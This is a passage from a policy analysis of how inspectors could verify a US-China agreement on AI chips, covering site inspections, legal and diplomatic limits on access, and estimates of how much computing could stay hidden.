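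Even empty racks can show what kind of computing a hall was for. A rack of four H100 servers needs about 40 kW, while an ordinary rack often needs 10 kW or less, so the H100 rack would have much heavier cables and circuit breakers. An H100 server also usually has eight fast network links, one for each chip, while a typical cloud server has one or two. These features would contradict an owner's claim that the hall stored videos, but they can't show that anyone trained a model there.

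Inspectors should interview technicians, guards, electricians and delivery drivers separately, because each knows different things about the site. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees among the people likely to know about an undeclared site. Few of them would know what the chips ran, but they could say when the racks arrived and how many there were.

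### Innocent explanations

Most data centers are not AI training sites, and sites in other industries also use 40 MW. Inspectors would have to test the owner's explanation against evidence that is hard to fabricate in a day or two.

| Owner's explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud computing or storage | Servers without AI chips; customers' contracts and bills | Racks wired for 40 kW; eight fast links per server |
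| Cryptocurrency mining | Single-purpose mining machines; income that matches the power used | AI chips; too little income for the power used |
| Scientific simulation | Named users with published results | Staff who can't describe the projects |
| AI service for customers | Chips listed in the ledger; steady traffic to outside users | Chips missing from the ledger; little outside traffic |
| Factory or cold store | Machinery that accounts for the load | Cooling pipes leading to rows of racks |
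| Data center not yet in use | Recent delivery dates; meter readings near zero | Months of steady power use |

Cryptocurrency mining is the easiest of these to check. Bitcoin mining machines make guesses at a mathematical puzzle and can't train an AI model. Baker and colleagues note that anyone can verify the results of mining quickly and with near certainty. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, at 40 MW they would make 2 × 10^18 guesses a second, about 0.2% of the worldwide total in late 2025. Miners worldwide earned about 450 bitcoins a day, so the warehouse should have earned about 0.9 a day. If it earned only 0.5, around 18 MW would have gone to something else. The check covers only past activity, though, and several mining companies have converted their sites to AI.

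Scientific simulation is much harder to rule out because it can use the same chips as AI training. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the code or how data moves between chips, or asking the owner to run simulations on other kinds of chips in future. They also recommend asking whether an explanation makes commercial sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would deserve more questions.

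### Managed access in a data center

Inspectors can find out whether a suspected warehouse is a computing site, and which chips it holds, without seeing any data. They can read the serial numbers printed on the hardware and don't need to open the drives that store model weights and customers' files. The host could switch off the screens, cover labels with customers' names, and have its own technician handle the servers while an inspector watches.

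If the serial numbers are sensitive, the two sides could use an information barrier, a device that compares a measurement with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. Britain and Norway described this device in a working paper presented to the NPT Review Conference (2010), when they were studying how inspectors might check a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In the warehouse, a sealed reader could scan serial numbers, compare them with the ledger and display only how many were not in the ledger. Both sides would need to examine the reader beforehand to trust it.

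Practice inspections provide some evidence that hosts can protect secrets during such visits. Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, describes six practice challenge inspections at British government sites over two years. Tucker records among the lessons of the British trials that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, and that inspectors became suspicious when the host seemed too helpful. UKNI (2012), a joint program of Britain and Norway, reports a later exercise on how the host's security measures affect an inspection. But none of these hosts was trying to hide a real violation.

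The Chemical Weapons Convention's protections for inspected sites would have to be changed for an AI agreement. The Convention lets the host cover computers and log them off. This is harmless when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but in a data center it would hide the main evidence. A host that does this must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the covered equipment is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it may choose to lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway. From there, an inspector could count racks but probably couldn't tell an H100 server from an ordinary one.

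Nuclear inspectors can use radiation measurements to check an object they can't open. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a field test of procedures, including these measurements, for confirming that items were not nuclear. AI chips don't give off radiation, so the host would have to open at least a few servers that the inspectors chose.

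*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. This is sensible at a large declared site, but an undeclared warehouse has no such equipment to check.

Managed access is also less useful when the number of chips is secret. A military or intelligence agency might not want a rival to know that it has 28,600 H100s. The arrangement with Iraq gave inspectors no access to the "most secret rooms" of national security sites. If an AI agreement had the same exception, a state could put its undeclared chips in such rooms.

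### Finding out what the chips ran

To learn what the chips ran, inspectors have to examine logs, code or saved models, which are what the host most wants to protect. One option is to let very few people see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "clean room" as an isolated environment for analyzing sensitive information, and a "clean team" as people who may see that information but take no part in their organization's competitive decisions. A clean team could read the warehouse's job logs on the premises and report only whether they contained a run above the agreed limit.

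In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have examined and trust, where software could test secret files without revealing them to anyone. Inspectors could take sealed copies of the warehouse's drives there. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on data center computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

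Neither method can recover data that the owner has already erased. If the chips are still running, inspectors could measure their power use, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could probably disguise its work unless inspectors also had temporary access to the code. Records held elsewhere may be more useful. SIPRI's (2023) report on past nuclear weapon inspections includes an appendix on visits to trading houses and techniques for searching computers there securely. Inspectors could similarly visit the company that sold or repaired the servers. That company might know when the chips were in heavy use, though probably not what they were computing.

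The inspectors' report should give separate findings on what the site is, whether its chips were declared, and what they had run. It might state that a suspected warehouse was a 40 MW computing site, that 27,000 of its chips were missing from the chip ledger, and that inspectors could not determine what they had run. If the agreement requires states to declare every large cluster, the first two findings establish a violation. If it only limits training runs, the state could admit to having the chips and claim that it had used them for something harmless. Drafters should therefore make it a violation to have an undeclared cluster, whatever it was running.

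### False alarms and spying

Many visits would find a bitcoin mine or an ordinary data center. How much that should reassure other governments depends on how much notice the owner had. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence makes it 30% likely that a warehouse hides AI chips. If inspectors arrive two hours after giving notice and would find hidden chips 95% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 2%. If the owner had several days and inspectors would find the chips only 20% of the time, finding none lowers it only to about 26%. A late visit that finds nothing can therefore embarrass the government that made the accusation, even though most of the suspicion remains.

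Andersson Sundén and colleagues (AMC Insights, 2026) propose that some visits be triggered automatically. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly would prompt an inspection. This would spare governments the diplomatic strain of accusing one another. But negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and with a low threshold, inspectors would visit many factories that had broken no rules.

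A state might also request a visit in order to spy. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which supported Iraq's complaints about the inspectors. The chemical treaty bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team, although the requesting state can send an observer. Inspectors may not look for information unrelated to the suspected violation or keep any they collect by accident. For AI sites, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner take apart a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices to check for hidden functions. These measures can't stop an inspector from remembering the layout of a military computing hall.

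### Random visits

Inspectors could choose some sites by lottery from a list of all large power connections, so that a visit to a warehouse would not imply suspicion of its owner. Random visits would also give inspectors practice and show them what ordinary sites look like. The Additional Protocol would not allow such visits in most places.

A simple lottery is a poor way to find a hidden site. If a country has 500 large connections outside its declared data centers and inspectors visit 50 a year, a secret site has a 10% chance of a visit in a year and only 2.5% in 90 days. Inspectors would do much better with a weighted lottery. If they gave the ten most suspicious sites ten times the usual chance, each would have about a 20% chance of a visit in 90 days and more than 50% in a year. They would have to keep the weights secret, since an owner who knew them could tell whether inspectors suspected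 the site. But then the host state couldn't check that the lottery was fair, so it might want a neutral party to oversee the draw.

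## What access would states realistically grant?

Two-hour notice and weighted lotteries would help inspectors only if governments agreed to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop inspectors before any technical problem does. The most detailed proposals would require far more access than the United States or China has publicly discussed. Both countries' laws and their behavior under older treaties give some idea of what they might accept.

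### What the proposals ask for

MIRI's draft treaty is the most demanding proposal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit a new run of that size.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so this cap works well for enforcing the ban on runs of that size. But the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which runs legally require monitoring, in 18 days, so an owner could carry out such runs on an unmonitored cluster.

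Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Intelligence services and national police would look for chips elsewhere using supply-chain records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The United States and China would lead the executive council, and each could carry out its own verification. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could go as far as disrupting a secret project. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak sensitive information and that there is no political will for such an agreement yet.

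With a limit as low as 16 chips, inspectors would need the right to enter almost any building to look for everything the draft covers. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which would fit in a garage.

The Uppsala proposal, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, would rely more on data. Anomalies in a monitoring network would trigger visits, member states could also request them, and inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely. Every government would have to commit in advance to opening a site whenever the data crossed an agreed threshold.

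Companies might worry that people who had inspected them would leave to work for their competitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to keep people who understand large clusters, and some of them would probably make that move.

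On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers on what the two countries could verify together. The researchers examine how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that outsiders can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. This is a more modest starting point than MIRI's. The mixed authorship suggests that researchers in both countries can at least agree on the questions. However, checking specific claims mainly tests whether a declaration is correct, and a state could prove many claims about its declared data centers while still having an undeclared one.

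### Search warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable government searches, including searches of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get an administrative warrant without evidence against the owner if they chose the business under a neutral plan. The court has made exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels. Congress could try to add large data centers, but the courts might take years to decide whether it had succeeded.

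The United States could not avoid this problem by signing a treaty, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights. Congress therefore wrote warrant requirements into the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, it needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of a declared plant, but a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. To get a criminal warrant, it has to show a judge probable cause, meaning specific evidence that searching that place will turn up evidence of a crime.

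The same law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, even though the convention gives members no such right. The law also forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Any treaty on AI chips would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators would probably demand similar conditions.

Suppose the 40 MW warehouse from the previous section were in Texas and inspectors wanted to enter it. A satellite image of its chillers and a list of unmatched serial numbers might persuade a judge to issue a warrant, but only if Congress had made it a crime to own an undeclared cluster. If the best evidence came from a foreign intelligence service, that service might not want an American judge to see it. Asking for consent first would warn the owner, so a law on AI inspections should let the government get its warrant before anyone contacts the site.

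The Uppsala proposal fits American law better than inspections based on another government's accusation. A rule that sends inspectors to every site with a certain pattern of power use looks much like the neutral plan that the court accepted in 1978. A lottery could also qualify, although a judge would probably want to see the secret weights used in the draw.

Inspectors would face fewer legal problems if they observed sites from outside. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed no warrant to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air, but in 2001 it ruled that police needed one to point a thermal camera at a home. A thermal image of an industrial warehouse would therefore probably be legal without a warrant, while one of a home garage with two servers would not. Under the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, inspectors would need to check homes, which American law protects most.

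The US government can require declarations much more easily than it can open buildings to inspectors. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have gone only to the US government, and the threshold for clusters was about 6,000 times higher than MIRI's.

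### What China has let inspectors see

The Chinese government can order a company to admit inspectors, so warrants would not be the obstacle there. But companies have little freedom to cooperate with foreigners on their own. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and national interests, and revised its state secrets law in 2024. An engineer who answered an inspector's questions about a data center could face prosecution unless the agreement protected interviews.

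These laws require the government's permission but don't prevent the government from giving it, so they are better evidence of what China's leaders want to protect than of what those leaders could allow.

Under its treaties, China accepts inspections at sites it has declared. The IAEA inspects civilian plants China has offered for inspection, including a Russian-supplied enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. OPCW inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants and former weapons facilities hundreds of times.

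China has been much warier of visits to suspected sites. While negotiating the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, it opposed letting governments use their own intelligence to justify an inspection, and wanted a larger majority to approve each one. To satisfy China, negotiators raised the requirement from a simple majority of the Executive Council to 30 of its 51 members. An agreement that let a data anomaly trigger an inspection automatically, without a vote, would be hard to reconcile with that position.

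Chinese strategists have long argued that secrecy protects a smaller nuclear arsenal, because an enemy that can't find the weapons can't be sure of destroying them. China may also see secrecy about its chips as protection. An accurate count would show how far its computing capacity lags behind America's and how many of its chips were smuggled.

China's objection to chip tracking may be partly commercial. In 2025, China summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that any existed, but regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, which also helped Huawei sell its own. A tracking system that both governments could examine would address the security concern, but Chinese officials might still prefer to keep American chips out.

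Two commercial cases are more encouraging. For over a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress passed a law that would have removed those companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing, and in 2022 China agreed to the inspections. The American inspectors chose the files themselves, worked in Hong Kong, and reported that they had received complete access.

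In October 2022, the US Commerce Department threatened to restrict exports to companies whose governments blocked checks on how they used American goods. By December, it had removed about two dozen Chinese companies from a warning list after checking them with the Chinese government's cooperation. Chinese officials arrange and attend these visits, so the companies get plenty of notice.

In both cases, China would have lost something valuable by refusing. The United States may have less to offer China in return for letting inspectors examine AI chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. A threat to withhold advanced American chips will not persuade China to admit inspectors if it expects to get none either way.

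### Military computing

Both governments would almost certainly demand an exemption for military and intelligence computing, like the National Security Exclusion that the United States kept when it accepted the Additional Protocol.

An exemption for military bases alone would be relatively easy to define, but much military computing takes place elsewhere. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve ordinary customers. China encourages its companies and armed forces to share technology. If one hall on a commercial campus holds classified work, the government could claim that a military exemption covers the hall, or even the whole campus.

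An agreement could limit the exemption by requiring each state to list its exempt sites and let inspectors meter the power lines outside. A site whose metered power never exceeded 3 MW could not complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, even with Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, unless it generated its own power. But many bases already use more than the 4.6 MW that such a run needs, and a government could object that the readings would reveal when a base was busy.

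*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes monitoring computing for military AI and leaving general-purpose models alone. The paper argues that this would do less damage to innovation and privacy. That is probably true, and companies would object less. But inspectors would be asking for access to the computing that governments most want to hide. A developer could also avoid the rules by training a general-purpose model and adapting it for military use later.

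### Trade secrets

Companies would reveal little if inspectors only counted their chips, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of how many the largest American sites hold. Job logs are more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them which experiments a company had tried and which had failed. Chip factories and packaging plants closely guard the share of their products that work, and inspectors would need that figure to reconcile the components with the finished chips.

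American chemical companies accepted inspections after a long debate about the same concerns. A 1998 law lets a company sue the US government for damages if an inspection team wrongs it. A similar rule for AI would reassure companies, although the government might hesitate to accept liability for a model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States let the Soviet Union station inspectors at a private company's weapons plant. The plant, one of those monitored under the treaty, belonged to Hercules in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. But both governments knew exactly what the inspectors were looking for, which limited what else the inspectors needed to see.

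### Third countries that host chips

A developer can use chips in another country. The White House has alleged, for example, that the Chinese company Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Thailand. An agreement between the United States and China would not give inspectors the right to enter a Thai data center, so Thailand would have to join the agreement or make a separate arrangement.

Host countries have a strong reason to cooperate because most of them depend on imported chips, which the draft treaty would deny to countries outside it. The United States already obtains some access through export licenses. In 2024 it created a program that lets approved foreign data centers receive chips more easily if they accept on-site reviews.

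*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year. The checks would establish whether the chips remain where their license allows, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. US officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. China would be unlikely to trust American officials to check sites used by American companies, so independent auditors would be the best of these options for a joint regime.

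The agreement should require both the host country and the company that uses the chips to declare them. Inspectors could then compare the two declarations, as they would compare the records of a chip's buyer and seller. If only one had to report, each might claim the other was responsible.

Trump said in November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If he enforces this, inspectors will need fewer agreements with host countries, but more of the world's chips will be in buildings that American search law protects.

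### Daley's argument about assurance and secrecy

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that governments may become more resistant to monitoring as it improves. He draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building, as they do in a data center.

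Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying limits what monitors can see, and the limits leave doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better AI makes the loop worse because it can extract more from the same data, including data that the other side stored years earlier.

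Suppose a laboratory has to report every hour how many of its chips are training models. A rival could see when each large run started, how long it lasted and how often it crashed, so the laboratory offers a monthly average instead. But a secret ten-day run on a third of its chips would raise that average by only about 11 percentage points, and the laboratory could attribute the increase to ordinary experiments. The other side's legislators would see this weakness and ask for the hourly figures again.

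Political opponents can also exaggerate a real technical problem. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects the same dispute over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

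Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He also wants both countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists from many countries did this for the test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability is achievable against a determined state.

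Others are more optimistic about the technology. Lawfare and Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Tsinghua University, Beijing), both argue that cryptography lets one side prove a result to the other without revealing the data behind it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technologies could let both countries pace automated AI development without taking each other's word. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checks on a cluster's network traffic that don't require both sides to trust the same processor.

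These methods answer part of Daley's objection, because they could greatly reduce what a state reveals when it proves how it used its declared chips. But a rival could still combine many small proofs with satellite images and hiring records, and Daley is right that no protocol can prevent this. The methods also don't help with hidden sites, because a state will not run a proof on a cluster it denies having.

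I think Daley's loop is a bigger problem for workload checks than for the search for undeclared chips. Inspectors who count chips at a packaging plant or read serial numbers in a warehouse learn almost nothing about how a laboratory trains its models, but they learn how much computing power a country has and where it is. That information matters to a military planner, though satellite images already show the largest sites.

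Some of the information may be less sensitive than governments assume. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand most industry-level technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. This is reasonable for general trends in AI, but it doesn't apply to the location of a government's chips.

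NIPP, an American defense think tank, rejects the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industrial base (NIPP, 2026). This argument is stronger against capping AI than against counting chips, which NIPP itself lists as an industrial input. It still shows how an American opponent of an agreement would argue in the Senate.

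### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the talks made no meaningful progress and that Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*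 that the dialogue would meet by November.

Even for the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A declaration of chips would need the same two steps. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

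Four days after the September announcement, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, according to The Standard (2026). The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, rather than count chips. The accord may get companies used to outside auditors, but it gives no foreign government any access.

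Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention inspections when he described the plans for the dialogue on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to set up the incident channel and exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together, according to a Chinese state news agency's account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On November 20, Trump announced that he and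 Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be or how the two countries would apply them. The two were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The guardrails are a change for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add any. But neither leader has publicly proposed a way to verify them. Inspectors would have nothing to check until the two countries agreed on a rule for chips, sites or training runs.

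Researchers disagree about whether the dialogue should take up verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also favors a modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

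These positions can be combined. Technical experts from both countries could jointly test seals, chip readers and power meters without committing either government to an inspection. If relations improved later, negotiators would already know which methods worked. If the governments put off this testing until both leaders wanted an agreement, they might face the long delay that Daley describes.

### A ranking of access rights

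The table ranks access rights from easiest to hardest to obtain. The order is a judgment based on the laws, treaties and commercial cases above, and on the assumption that relations between the United States and China remain roughly as they were in late 2026.

| Rank | Access right | Main reason for its place | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watching from satellites without interference | Governments already do it without permission | Large undeclared sites |
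| 2 | Declarations of large data centers and total chips | No foreigner enters a building; the United States has already planned domestic reports | Nothing alone, but gives inspectors a list to test |
| 3 | Visits to commercial data centers in third countries | Hosts want chips, and sellers can demand access in return | Undeclared chips at known sites abroad |
| 4 | Chip counts at declared commercial data centers in the United States and China | Both already admit inspectors to declared chemical plants | Missing chips and undeclared halls |
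| 5 | Sales records and inspectors at packaging plants | Few plants, but the records reveal output and failure rates | Chips missing from the ledger |
| 6 | Checks on what declared chips are running | Companies' most valuable secrets are at stake, and the technology is immature | Undeclared use of known chips |
| 7 | Visits to suspected commercial sites at 24 hours' notice | American warrants, Chinese resistance and fear of spying | Undeclared sites, if the chips are still there |
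| 8 | The same visits at two hours' notice | Too little time to protect secrets or argue over a warrant | Undeclared sites, before the owner can empty them |
| 9 | Entry to military and intelligence sites | Both governments insist on exemptions | Secret state projects |

Access to chip plants and their records is the least certain. Taiwan and South Korea might open theirs if the United States asked, but China is building its own chip industry partly to escape foreign control. China might admit inspectors to a data center full of American chips years before it let them into a plant that packages Huawei's chips.

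A crisis could change the order quickly. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they wanted once it decided to prove it had given up its weapons. If a serious AI accident convinced both governments that the other's secret project could harm them, they might accept short-notice visits that they would now refuse. Fear could also have the opposite effect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous AI development, in which he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

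Negotiators could make the seventh right more useful by splitting the visit in two. Inspectors would reach the perimeter two hours after giving notice, watch the exits and measure the building's heat, but wait up to 24 hours to go inside. The delay would give the owner time to cover screens and the government time to get a warrant. The servers could not leave unseen if inspectors had the right to look inside every vehicle.

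## How much hidden computing could escape detection, and would it matter?

Even with good access rights, inspectors would probably miss some chips in exempt military halls or in buildings that nobody suspects. Negotiators would have to decide how many hidden chips they can tolerate and how quickly inspectors must detect a larger number. Nuclear inspectors have used numerical answers to both questions for decades.

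### The amount that matters and the time to find it

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing, and is set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. Other materials need more processing, so inspectors allow three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

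For computing, the significant amount would be the number of chips that can complete a forbidden run within a set time. For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, that is the 32,500 H100s of the earlier example. The time limit would be the length of the run, which depends on the size of the hidden stock:

days to finish = 2.9 million chip-days ÷ number of hidden H100s

With 32,500 chips, the run takes 90 days, but with 300,000 it takes ten. Inspectors therefore have less time to find a large stock than a small one. If governments need 30 days to agree on a response, inspectors have to find the 32,500 chips within 60 days. Annual visits would be far too slow, since the chips could finish four runs between visits.

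Chips can start a new training run as soon as the last one ends, whereas plutonium is used up in a bomb. Inspectors can also prevent a bomb by recovering stolen plutonium, but seizing chips after a training run ends doesn't undo the training, because the owner can keep a copy of the finished model on a few disks.

The number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling, whereas the significant amount of plutonium hardly changes over decades. If the number of chips falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI's draft treaty cites, matching a model that needs 32,500 H100s today would take about 1,200 in three years and 134 in five, which would fit in 17 servers. An agreement meant to keep hidden facilities from reaching that capability would need a procedure for regularly lowering the number of chips it treats as significant.

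### Plan A's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how many chips would escape detection. In July 2026, it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

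*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a co-author. The governments would start with the giant data centers, which use too much electricity to hide easily, and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too.

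The project also estimated how many chips a government could divert, in a supplement on covert projects that a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A hidden share of 1.5% is just beyond the pessimistic end of this range.

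These figures are judgments about an untried agreement. The project's team members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The assumed one-year head start may be too optimistic, because governments could easily negotiate for longer than that, and a state could start hiding chips as soon as it took the talks seriously.

The median counts the chips that China could acquire, without allowing for the chance of later detection. 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be easier to acquire in secret than to run in secret. Their 16-bit performance would equal that of about 375,000 Rubin chips, which would draw more than 900 MW. Plan A describes a hypothetical Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply electricity and cooling water, but the builders would still have to hide the construction and deliveries.

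The 98.5% figure can also refer to different totals. Alexander writes at one point that the United States could be confident of tracking at least 98.5% of *China's* chips, but the interval in the supplement is a share of the *world's* computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5% of China's chips would therefore mean hiding about 15,000 H100-equivalents, while hiding 1.5% of the world's would mean hiding about 300,000, nearly 30% of what Chinese companies owned.

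### From a percentage to training runs

Even if a regime tracks 98.5% of chips, the missing 1.5% is a large number that grows with the world's stock. The table shows how many 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP the hidden chips could carry out at once. The figure for the end of 2026 is the stock at the end of 2025 plus Epoch AI's forecast of NVIDIA's output for 2026. It leaves out other chip makers, so it is probably too low. The figure for 2029 is the AI Futures Project's assumption.

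| World stock in H100-equivalents | Hidden chips at 1.5% | Runs at once | Share inspectors must track to prevent even one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 300,000 | 9 | 99.84% |
| 43 million (end of 2026) | 645,000 | 20 | 99.92% |
| 200 million (start of 2029) | 3,000,000 | 92 | 99.98% |

Even at the optimistic end of the project's range, 0.1% of the stock at the end of 2026 would be 43,000 chips, which could finish one run in 68 days. To keep the hidden stock below the significant amount, inspectors would have to become ten times more thorough between 2025 and 2029, because the world would have ten times as many chips.

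The same hidden chips seem much less important when compared with the monitored ones. According to figures given in the AI Futures Project discussion, the covert Chinese program in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research and development. In 90 days, the covert program could complete 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times as much as the forbidden run. The monitored research chips could complete 200 times as much as the covert program in the same period.

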